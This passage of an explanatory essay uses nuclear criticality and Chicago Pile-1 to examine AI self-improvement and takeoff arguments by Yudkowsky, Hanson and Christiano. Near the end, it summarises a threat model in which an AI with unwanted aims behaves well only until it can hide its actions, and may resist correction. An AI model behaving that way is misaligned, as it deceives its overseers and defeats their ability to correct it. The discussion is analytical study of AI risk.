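# Nuclear criticality, the first reactor and the Trinity ignition calculation as analogies for AI

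## Chain reactions, criticality and why AI researchers cite them

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) draw analogies to three episodes from nuclear history. One is the discovery that a chain reaction of splitting atoms dies out below a certain threshold and sustains itself and grows above it. Another is the first deliberate crossing of that threshold, at Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. According to *The First Reactor*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) history, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi started the pile on December 2, 1942, in a racquets court beneath the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. The third is a calculation made before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Physicists on the bomb project asked whether the bomb's heat could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere,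 and they calculated that it would not.

AI researchers cite all three cases in a dispute about trial and error. Under the iterative approach, developers make AI safe by deploying it in steps, observing the failures and correcting them, much as engineers did with aircraft. The first-try premise holds that this will not work for the decisive AI system, which must be safe on the first attempt because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Both sides can draw on the nuclear cases. Fermi approached criticality in small steps with instruments running, but he also knew beforehand roughly where the threshold lay. The Trinity physicists could not test atmospheric ignition on a small scale, so they had to rely on their calculations. Whether AI has a threshold that anyone can calculate in advance is a separate question from whether a calculation could rule out a catastrophe before the first test.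 Both questions require some background physics.

### The loop that AI researchers have in mind

The supposed threshold for AI concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by this loop. The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, so this machine could design still better ones, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

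AI systems could do all the research on their successors without causing an intelligence explosion, if they gained less from each round than from the one before. I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treated the size of these gains as the open question. He also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy run by software copies of human brains and concluded that it would double in a matter of months, but nobody in that model is smarter than a person.

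Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to illustrate a process whose output feeds back into it, and said in a footnote that he did not intend it as an argument by analogy. He borrowed the number k from the pile and described it as the "return on investment" for neutrons.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron will usually split into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, 2.42 on average according to DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text for reactor staff. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the pile, or be absorbed without causing fission. The balance among these outcomes determines the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes.

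Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them through repeated collisions. Fermi's team used graphite, and many power reactors use water or heavy water.

DOE follows 1,000 neutrons through one round in a reactor where k is exactly 1. A few early fissions by fast neutrons raise the number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out before slowing. Uranium-238, the common isotope, captures another 180 as they slow, without splitting. A further 100 leak out after slowing. That leaves 620, of which the moderator and other non-fuel material absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495 and releases an average of 2.02 neutrons for each one. This is fewer than the 2.42 released per fission because some absorptions cause no fission. The next round starts with 1,000 neutrons again.

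A designer can change every entry in that account. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so a large heap of uranium and graphite can reach the threshold when a small heap of the same materials cannot. Cadmium absorbs neutrons strongly, so pushing a cadmium rod into the pile lowers k and pulling it out raises k.

When k is below 1, a pile is subcritical and its reaction dies out. When k equals 1, the pile is critical and the reaction holds steady. When k is above 1, the pile is supercritical and the reaction grows. Engineers use "critical" only when k is exactly 1, but looser writing, including Yudkowsky's, uses it for any pile with k above 1.

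### Why a difference of about a thousandth matters

One round from neutron to fission to neutron is a generation. If a pile starts with N₀ neutrons and a generation lasts l seconds, the number after t seconds is

N(t) = N₀ × k^(t/l)

The exponent t/l is the number of generations that have passed. Each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k, so even a tiny departure from k = 1 eventually has a large effect. If two piles start with 1,000 neutrons each, one with k = 0.9994 and the other with k = 1.0006, then after 10,000 generations the first has two or three neutrons left and the second has about 403,000.

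Real piles have a continuing supply of neutrons, because a few uranium nuclei are always splitting spontaneously and reactor operators often add a neutron source on purpose. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) says that if a source adds S neutrons in every generation, the population of a subcritical pile climbs and then settles at S/(1 − k). With k = 0.6 and 100 neutrons added each generation, it settles at 250. With k = 0.9994 and the same source, it settles at about 167,000. With k = 1.0006, the population never settles.

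The two piles are hard to tell apart early on. If both start with no neutrons and receive 100 per generation, after 100 generations the subcritical pile holds about 9,700 and the supercritical one about 10,300. After 10,000 generations the counts are roughly 166,000 and 67 million. An operator who does not know k has to wait to see whether the count levels off.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The formula counts generations. How long they last in seconds depends on a peculiarity of fission, and reactors would be unusable without it.

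More than 99% of fission neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge within about a ten-trillionth of a second of the split. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from fission products such as bromine-87 that must first undergo a radioactive decay before they can emit a neutron. Delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total for uranium-235, according to *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a volume of DOE's training handbook. DOE sorts their parent nuclei into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 seconds to almost a minute. The average delay is 12.5 seconds.

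A prompt neutron also takes time to cause the next fission, since it has to slow down and wander until a nucleus absorbs it. DOE gives this time as about 0.05 milliseconds in a water-moderated reactor. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004) gives about one millisecond for a CANDU, a Canadian design that uses heavy water. Both times are far shorter than 12.5 seconds.

Now suppose that k is 1.003. A thousand fissions lead to 1,003 more, but about 6.5 of those depend on delayed neutrons. Prompt neutrons alone would cause only 996.5, too few to sustain the reaction, so the neutron population can rise only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. The reactor is supercritical, but the reaction grows slowly enough for a person to control.

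That protection ends when k exceeds 1 by about the delayed fraction, which for uranium-235 means a k near 1.0065. Prompt neutrons alone can then sustain the reaction, and it grows too fast for an operator to control. This state is called prompt critical. Reactor engineers measure the distance to it in dollars and cents. One dollar is an excess equal to the whole delayed fraction, and one cent is a hundredth of that. Plutonium-239 has a delayed fraction of only 0.21%, so its dollar is about a third the size of uranium-235's and an operator has a correspondingly smaller margin.

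Prompt critical is a point on a continuous scale. Neutrons behave the same just above it as just below, and DOE describes it as a convenient marker for the change from the delayed-neutron time scale to the much shorter prompt-neutron one. A reactor that gets close to prompt critical is already likely to suffer damage, and past that point its power can rise by several thousand percent in under a second.

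### How long a doubling takes

Chicago Pile-1 is a good worked example because its k and its observed growth are both on record. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, puts k at about 1.0006 with all neutron absorbers removed, an excess reactivity of about nine cents. Yudkowsky, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, wrote that the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

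A doubling takes n generations, where k^n = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln k. For k = 1.0006, that is 0.6931 / 0.0005998, or about 1,155 generations.

If all neutrons were prompt and each generation took one millisecond, a doubling would take about 1.2 seconds. The millisecond is a figure for CANDU reactors, and the Chicago pile used graphite, so the figure needs checking. DOE's comparison of moderators implies that graphite absorbs slow neutrons at about a sixtieth of the rate of water. At that rate, a neutron moving at the standard slow speed of 2,200 metres per second would last about 12 milliseconds in pure graphite. In a working pile, the uranium absorbs most neutrons much sooner. If graphite absorbs a tenth of them, which is a reasonable assumption, the lifetime drops to about 1.2 milliseconds, so one millisecond is the right order of magnitude.

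With delayed neutrons included, the average generation time is 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.082 seconds. Nearly all of that comes from the delayed neutrons, even though they are fewer than one in a hundred. A doubling takes 1,155 generations, or 95 seconds.

This is close to two minutes, but the averaging is a shortcut that works only while the excess is small compared with 0.65%. Near prompt critical, it would wrongly apply the delayed neutrons' lag to the prompt ones. DOE gives a better formula for a steady rise. Power grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, in (β − ρ)/(λρ) seconds, where β is the delayed fraction, ρ is the excess (k − 1)/k and λ is the rate at which the parent nuclei decay, between 0.08 and 0.1 per second here. With the Chicago numbers, this gives a doubling time of 68 to 85 seconds, which is further from the observed two minutes. The most likely reason is the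 value used for k. A two-minute doubling corresponds to k of about 1.0004, and the Smyth figure applies to a pile with every absorber out. A rod left partly in, or some rounding, would explain the difference.

Yudkowsky gave a different figure for the prompt-only case. He wrote that with k = 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction in the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that k, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation would last 0.087 milliseconds. This is close to the 0.06 milliseconds in a worked example from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training notes, and to DOE's value for water-moderated reactors, but it does not fit a graphite-moderated reactor like the pile.

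| Assumption | Time per generation | Doubling time at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, water-moderated (DOE) | 0.05 ms | 0.06 s |
| Prompt only, IAEA example | 0.06 ms | 0.07 s |
| Prompt only, implied by Yudkowsky | 0.087 ms | 0.1 s |
| Prompt only, heavy water (*CANDU Fundamentals*) | 1 ms | 1.2 s |
| Prompt and delayed, averaged | 82 ms | 95 s |
| Chicago Pile-1, as reported | not applicable | 120 s |

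The doubling time of a tenth of a second is therefore probably too short by a factor of about twelve. Ten doublings multiply the neutrons roughly a thousandfold. On Yudkowsky's figure that takes one second, too fast for anyone to react. On the corrected figure it takes about 12 seconds, which might give an alert person time to drop a control rod. With delayed neutrons controlling the rate, it took some twenty minutes. His point that the delayed neutrons made the experiment manageable still holds, though the margin is smaller.

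His hypothetical pile is also less like the real one than the matching "1.0006" makes it seem. For prompt neutrons alone to reach that value, the full k has to be about 1.007, so Fermi's team would have had to exceed the threshold by about twelve times as much as they did.

### Reactors, prompt-critical reactors and bombs

A power reactor at constant output is critical, with k at 1. To raise the power, an operator lifts k slightly above 1, waits, and brings it back to 1. In normal operation, k never comes near the prompt-critical value.

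Power rises much faster in a reactor beyond that value. In an IAEA example with an excess of 0.012, about $1.71, and delayed neutrons left out, power rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth. Over a full second, the formula gives a number with 87 digits, so something must end the reaction long before then. At Chernobyl, the destruction of the reactor ended it. *CANDU Fundamentals* attributes the explosion of the core to a rapid rise of this kind. Prompt criticality does not always destroy a reactor. TRIGA research reactors have specially designed fuel, and their operators make them prompt critical on purpose to produce short pulses of power.

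A bomb needs far more than prompt criticality, so conventional explosives compress the nuclear material until k for prompt neutrons is far above 1. Yudkowsky gives 2.3 as a plausible value. The material contains no moderator to slow the neutrons, so the generations are much shorter than in a moderated reactor. DOE puts the prompt generation time at around a millionth of a second in fast reactors, which also have no moderator, and it is even shorter in a bomb.

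At k = 2.3, a chain reaction takes about 67 generations to grow from one fission to as many fissions as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. At k = 1.0006, it takes about 94,000. This difference explains why a runaway reactor is a poor bomb, though it may be terrible for the people nearby. Its heat melts, boils or scatters the core while only a small part of the fuel has split. A bomb has to complete its 67 or so generations before the material flies apart.

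### What heat does to k

In a working reactor, k changes as fission heats the core. Whether it rises or falls depends on the reactor's design.

The quickest effect takes place in the fuel. Uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly in certain narrow bands of energy, and neutrons pass through those bands as they slow down. When the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster, and a neutron with an energy just outside a band may meet a nucleus whose motion makes up the difference. The bands in effect widen, so uranium-238 captures more neutrons. Physicists call this the Doppler effect. It lowers k immediately because fission deposits its heat in the fuel.

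The moderator responds some seconds later, too late to check a very fast rise. When water warms up it expands, and some of it leaves the core. With less water to slow them, more neutrons leak out or are captured by uranium-238, which lowers k. But water also absorbs neutrons, so losing some of it also pushes k up. Which effect is larger depends on how much water the core was designed to hold. In an under-moderated core, which has relatively little water for its fuel, the loss of slowing has the larger effect and warming lowers k. In an over-moderated core warming raises k, which raises power and heats the water further. DOE calls this a "dangerous cycle" and gives it as a reason for building water reactors under-moderated.

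These effects are large compared with the Chicago numbers. In one of DOE's sample problems, each degree Fahrenheit of warming in the moderator reduces the excess by 0.000082. If a reactor like that started with k at 1.0006, warming by only about 7 °F (4 °C) would bring k back to 1, and its power would stop rising without anyone moving a control rod.

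## The reactor as a picture of self-improving AI

### Turing's pile and von Neumann's threshold

People began comparing minds to nuclear piles within a decade of the first pile. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, did so while answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which he took from Ada Lovelace's writing on Charles Babbage's planned computer. If so, he wrote, a person can inject an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared such a machine to "an atomic pile of less than critical size", where the injected idea is like a neutron arriving from outside and the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile.

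Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In the smallish proportion that were supercritical, a single idea could grow into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He left the question open and said the passage was not a convincing argument.

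A subcritical mind in this sense can still be productive. If each idea leads to 0.9 more on average, one idea from outside becomes ten in all. But in Turing's analogy, the ideas don't change the mind that has them. He was asking about originality, and self-improvement came into the comparison later. To build an intelligent machine, he recommended making a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He did not expect the first one to be good, and he thought its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

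The mathematician John von Neumann looked for a threshold of complexity in machines that build other machines. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* traces his theory to five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks edited and completed his work on the subject as the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A factory is more complicated than its products, so machines that make machines ought to get simpler with each generation. Living things reproduce without that decline, and their descendants have sometimes become more complex. Von Neumann wanted to know how complex a machine must be before its descendants can do the same. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he called copying alone trivial because crystals do it without growing more complex.

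Von Neumann's threshold is a closer analogy to recursive self-improvement than Turing's, because each round produces a new machine. But a system that crosses it may still improve slowly. Life on Earth crossed it billions of years ago, and it took nearly all the time since then for a species that could build a reactor to evolve.

### Yudkowsky's pile

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. One of them, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes three ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump. In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible, as when farming led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did.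 A cycle repeatedly feeds its output back into its input, and Yudkowsky's example is Fermi's pile.

Yudkowsky argued that a process can repeat the same step and still change its behavior abruptly, since a slight change in k can determine whether the reaction in a pile settles down or keeps growing. He wrote that students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. He called the analogy with self-improving AI "inexact" and left readers to work it out for themselves.

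One extra layer on Fermi's pile would not have hurt the students. The number of neutrons doubled slowly enough that a surprised physicist could have pushed a rod back in, provided he was watching his instruments. Someone who kept adding uranium out of curiosity, as Yudkowsky described the risk in 2013, would have been in much more danger.

The 2013 report uses k to sort opinions about AI into three scenarios. Yudkowsky calls the scenario where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). With w at one million and natural logarithms, the first attempt returns 13.81551 and the second 13.81552, so reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. Engineers might build an AI as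 able as von Neumann, but a million copies would accomplish only a little more than one. People would remain cheaper to employ, and life would go on much as before for centuries.

A k slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy already behaves this way, since people reinvest what they produce and growth has been roughly exponential for decades. AIs join that economy gradually and raise its growth rate, but no single AI matters much beside seven billion people. The upheaval is unprecedented but slow enough to give people some chance to react.

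The "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k far above 1. Yudkowsky's evidence for it comes from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can quickly use its gains to improve itself further, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. It might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal existing computing power. By the time those gains ran out, he supposed, it would be clever enough to predict protein structures, order custom proteins from online laboratories, and use them to build molecular machinery and faster processors.

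One step in that story has since happened without an intelligence explosion coming first. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from DeepMind, became good enough at predicting protein structures to replace some other methods. Predicting structures is only part of designing molecular machinery, so the scenario could still happen, but the example shows how hard it is to guess which abilities depend on crossing the threshold.

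### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky's reason for disclaiming an argument by analogy was that uranium atoms are not intelligent. He wanted a simple process to explain before a complicated one. The pile can then illustrate a claim about AI without being evidence for it. People who use it against the iterative approach need an argument along these lines, and every step has to hold for AI in its own right:

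1. Self-improvement feeds its output back into its input, because a better AI is better at AI research.
2. A loop of this kind has a threshold. Improvement peters out below it and compounds above it.
3. Above the threshold, improvement can go too fast for people to respond.
4. Safe behaviour below the threshold is therefore weak evidence about behaviour above it.
5. Developers therefore cannot make such an AI safe by trial and error.

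### Whether improvements multiply like neutrons

The feedback in the opening step is hard to deny once AI systems do AI research, but it is less clear that a single number can describe it. Uranium-235 nuclei are identical, so the average result of a thousand fissions predicts the next thousand, but discoveries are all different. A programmer who has made a piece of code twice as fast, for example, cannot apply the same trick to it again. Yudkowsky conceded this in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and said that it would keep a self-improving AI from being directly analogous to a heap of uranium, where the chain reaction grows almost perfectly smoothly at a calculable rate. He still suggested ignoring the details and asking what the AI's average multiplication factor is.

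Averaging over discoveries helps only if the average stays constant. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so an average over past discoveries may be too high for future ones. An insight like calculus would have the opposite effect, because it would make many later discoveries easier. There is also no agreed unit for counting discoveries. Ten improvements of 7% each come to about the same as one doubling, and an analyst who counts the doubling as one event and the small gains as ten will get a different k from one who measures both by their effect. These problems don't refute the claim that improvements lead to more improvements, but they do mean that k for AI, if it exists, summarizes a changing process, whereas k for a pile follows from its materials and shape.

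### Where a threshold would come from

A pile has two relevant quantities, k and the number of free neutrons. The uranium and graphite determine k, and k determines how fast the neutrons multiply. Adding neutrons to a subcritical pile does not make it supercritical, because neutrons do not add uranium or graphite. A commenter on a later argument between Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the simplest models of self-improvement have only one quantity, intelligence, which produces more of itself.

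The difference affects where the threshold lies. Take a simple model in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^a

where c is a positive constant and a expresses how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further gains. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, growth accelerates so sharply that I reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means that some limit outside the model must stop it. If a is less than 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. The dividing line is a value of a, and making the AI more intelligent does not change a. In this model nothing corresponds to adding the 57th layer.

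The commenter proposed fire as a better comparison. A small flame loses heat faster than it produces it and goes out, while a hotter one keeps itself going. The threshold is therefore a level of heat, the same quantity that grows. If heat H is produced at the rate H² and lost at the rate 10H, a fire starting at 9 dies and one starting at 11 spreads. But an AI that tries to improve itself and fails does not lose capability as a flame loses heat, so the reason fires have a threshold does not obviously carry over to AI.

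Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's growth would jump when it became able to do AI theory itself. An AI too weak for research contributes nothing to its own improvement, however fast it runs, and a slightly better one might contribute a good deal. This is plausible, but research consists of many tasks, and an AI may master some of them years before others, in which case its contribution would grow gradually.

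Treating hardware and software separately restores something like the pile's two quantities. The stock of chips might determine how much further progress each software improvement brings, as uranium determines k, while the software multiplies. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, criticises a plan to pause software progress at the brink of an intelligence explosion. Forethought compares the plan, in an analogy it calls flawed, to halting a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. If people lose control, the fire spreads much faster than it would have done before. Fuel gives the fire a second quantity too. What people accumulate before ignition can affect the speed afterwards, whether or not it affects the threshold.

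### Who had Fermi's model?

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a 2025 retelling, stresses how well Fermi understood his pile in advance. Tyrrell McAllister used the same point against Yudkowsky in a 2008 comment on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He wrote that Fermi used a powerful model to predict that something huge would happen between layers 56 and 57. McAllister argued that in the AI debate, Hanson was the one who claimed to have an established theory and a definite prediction, and Hanson gave Yudkowsky's scenario a low probability. Yudkowsky resembled someone warning Fermi that an unforeseen event at layer 32 might invalidate his calculation. A critic of Fermi would have had to find the error in that calculation, and McAllister wanted Yudkowsky to do the same with Hanson's.

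Another commenter answered that Hanson was not comparable to Fermi either. Fermi had described a precise mechanism and could confirm its predictions by experiment, while Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events. But the commenter added that Yudkowsky had produced no mathematical or detailed physical model, so his story showed only that a sudden takeoff was plausible, which Hanson had already granted. McAllister agreed that the comparison was a poor fit and said he had only wanted to ask for a more direct reply. Hanson conceded that economists' models of growth were far less precise than the model of fission. He claimed only that they were at least as constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's theories, and the commenter agreed.

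By 2013 Yudkowsky was making a similar concession. He wrote that too little was known about how minds work to make a prediction as precise as Fermi's, down to the pull of a particular rod, and he hoped to settle only coarser questions, such as whether self-improvement could go critical at all. An AI developer is then like a reactor builder who cannot calculate k, with good reason to be careful about adding uranium but no grounds for saying that the next layer will make the pile critical.

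### Delayed neutrons for AI

Growth can still be slow after k passes 1. At k = 1.001, a doubling takes 693 generations, which would be about a minute in Fermi's pile. If one generation of AI improvement took three months, a doubling would take 173 years. For AI to improve faster than its developers can keep up with, k has to be well above 1 or the generations have to be very short.

According to a commenter on the 2008 post, Hanson expected a situation in which Fermi could make a small error and still have time to insert the control rods, while Yudkowsky expected one in which Fermi had unknowingly built something close to a bomb.

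Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable, and Yudkowsky's definition of a prompt-critical AI suggests what their equivalent might be in self-improving AI. Some improvements take effect only after a factory has produced new chips. Others depend on a long training run, or on a laboratory experiment that more thinking can't shorten. People may also insist on reviewing each new system before it works on the next. Gains that have to wait for any of these correspond to delayed neutrons, and the rest correspond to prompt neutrons.

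Some invented numbers show how much depends on the split. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.2 more. Of these, p arrive within a week and d take a year. The improvements arriving this week are then p times last week's plus d times those of the same week last year, so the yearly growth factor G satisfies

p × G^(−1/52) + d × G^(−1) = 1

| Arriving within a week (p) | Arriving after a year (d) | Total k | Growth per year |
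|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | about 150-fold |

All four loops are supercritical by the same amount. In the first three, people have months to notice what is happening and decide what to do. In the last, the quick improvements sustain themselves, so the yearly delay hardly matters. Bottlenecks in AI research therefore hold growth back only if each improvement leads, on average, to fewer than one further improvement that avoids them.

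AI may have a much larger delayed share than uranium's 0.65%, which would leave a wide range in which growth is real but manageable. Uranium's share is fixed by physics, but AI's could shrink, because an AI might find ways to get more out of the chips it has or to replace slow experiments with quick ones. Human review is an even more fragile source of delay, because it lasts only as long as developers are willing to wait, and those in a race may not be willing.

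### The case for gradual growth

In the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that he thought loops of mutual improvement were common and usually came to little. Tools help people improve other tools, and some of these chains lead back to the tools that started them. Occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually quickly, but these bursts "usually run out quickly". He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones until it could take over most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

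Hanson's real-life UberTool was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. He had understood what computers could do long before most people, and he ran a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users, and that a few big ideas cannot replace them.

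Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked what he called recursivity, meaning the speed with which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would change the part of the loop that Engelbart could not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

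Engelbart's case is good evidence against the idea that every promising loop takes off. It is weaker evidence about AI, both for the reason Yudkowsky gave and because a company with enough computers could run thousands of copies of a capable AI and get many of the small insights from them. This reply doesn't answer Hanson's other point, that farming and industry spread without one group pulling so far ahead that it eliminated the rest. He attributed this mainly to information leaking between competitors. If AI research leaks in the same way, many developers will approach the threshold together, like neighbouring piles exchanging neutrons.

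Christiano also forecast gradual change, but for a different reason. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That means growth averaging about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth. He reasoned that an incredibly intelligent AI will have slightly worse predecessors, which will already be transforming the world. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would have been worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much and train one that was merely very profitable. Likewise, AI that is great at improving itself will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Christiano expected the performance of AI systems to rise fairly continuously and predictably, but he thought the risks might still appear abruptly.

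Yudkowsky went through this essay point by point in 2021. He agreed that an almost critical pile existed before the critical one, but said it came about an hour earlier. Because a multiplication factor of 0.999 produces very different behaviour from one of 1.001, he argued, a mediocre self-improving AI might come only days or months before a great one. He also denied that 95% of a technology brings close to 95% of its effects, since chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano had already responded to the chimpanzee example, arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, since the human case shows that a small change in design can produce very general abilities, whatever evolution was selecting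 for.

The pile supports Yudkowsky's argument less well here than the chimpanzees do. As the arithmetic of generations showed, the step from 0.999 to 1.001 is dramatic only where generations are very short. Nobody could make money from a nearly critical reactor, so there was no commercial reason to stay just below the threshold, whereas AI systems that fall short of an intelligence explosion are already worth selling. This difference supports Christiano's expectation of warning, though it gives little indication of how long the warning would last. Christiano's four-year doubling could also fail to appear for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep even very capable AI from showing up in economic output before more dangerous systems arrived.

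When asked for historical technologies that arrived abruptly, Yudkowsky included fission weapons. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explained that they arrived abruptly because they used a new source of energy, with nothing available between the chemical and nuclear scales. In 1940 no one had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. The threshold in a pile does not explain this jump, since chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to such a jump between energy sources.

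She considered whether the need for a critical mass might still explain the leap, by ruling out small, feeble nuclear weapons. The dates are evidence against this, because fission was unknown until 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over that whole period, they would have made around a thousand years of ordinary progress each year. So the comparison between AI and a pile is not, by itself, a reason to expect AI technology to arrive as suddenly as the bomb did.

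### What behaviour below the threshold can show

The pile fits poorly with the claim that behaviour below the threshold is weak evidence about behaviour above it, because k can be calculated from the level at which a subcritical pile settles. Something similar might be possible in AI research. When k is 0.5, every improvement made by people leads to one more from the loop. At 0.9 it leads to nine more, and at 0.99 to ninety-nine. A laboratory that could count improvements would see each one made by its researchers lead to more and more others as k approached 1. It would not get this warning if a single new system raised k from 0.5 to 1.5.

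Developers could use readings of this sort to estimate how fast an AI was likely to improve, but not to predict what it would then do. Yudkowsky's case that good behaviour may not last rests on a threshold unrelated to k, the point at which an AI can hide everything it does. An AI with aims its developers would reject, but able to hide only 95% of what it does, would expect to be caught and so would behave well. Once it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason to behave. The developers' record of good conduct would come entirely from systems that were too weak to get away with anything else. The argument does not need an intelligence explosion, since an AI that improved slowly could also cross this threshold. It does need the AI to have such aims and to reason about being caught, and the reactor analogy does not help in judging whether it would.

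Fast growth alone therefore doesn't show that trial and error will fail. Runaway growth in a reactor is itself the accident, but a very fast AI takeoff would not necessarily be bad, as Yudkowsky himself noted, because the harm depends on the AI's goals. Trial and error fails only if developers can't discover bad goals while the AI is weak and can't correct them once it is strong. If growth stays in the delayed range, developers have time to try. Yudkowsky remarked that uranium bricks don't try to shove the control rod back out, but an AI might work against the correction, so having time may not be enough.

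## How Fermi approached the threshold at Chicago Pile-1

The chain reaction's slow growth gave Fermi's team time to correct a mistake, but they also needed to know when that growth was about to start. They found out by taking measurements as they built the pile. Fermi described the work in a wartime report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), which stayed secret until November 1951. Its figures show how much he could predict beforehand and how much he had to learn during construction.

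### The test piles

The purity of the graphite and uranium affected k, and the pile's nearly 400 tons of graphite came from several manufacturers, so theory alone could not give an accurate value. The physicists built thirty smaller piles before the main one, according to DOE. None was big enough to sustain a reaction, but measurements on a small pile showed what k would be in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, where no neutrons could leak out.

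The test piles in Fermi's report were blocks about 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high, with a neutron source near the bottom. Neutrons spread upwards and became scarcer with height. At several heights the physicists placed foils of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and compared how active the foils became. This gave them b, the distance over which the number of neutrons fell by a factor of 2.718. They then calculated

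k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width of the pile and L depends on how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. The term 2π²/a² allows for neutrons escaping through the sides. In one pile, a was 256.9 cm, b was 62.74 cm and L² was 712 cm², which gives a k of 1.032.

A purer graphite raised that by 0.007, to 1.039. The increase is slightly more than the 0.0065 that separates a critical uranium reactor from a prompt-critical one, so the change of graphite supplier mattered a great deal.

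The team used these results to design a sphere 26 feet (8 metres) across, with about 75 layers of bricks and the best materials in the middle. They weren't sure it would be big enough, so they built it inside a tent of balloon cloth. If k fell short, they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons.

### Finding the threshold from below

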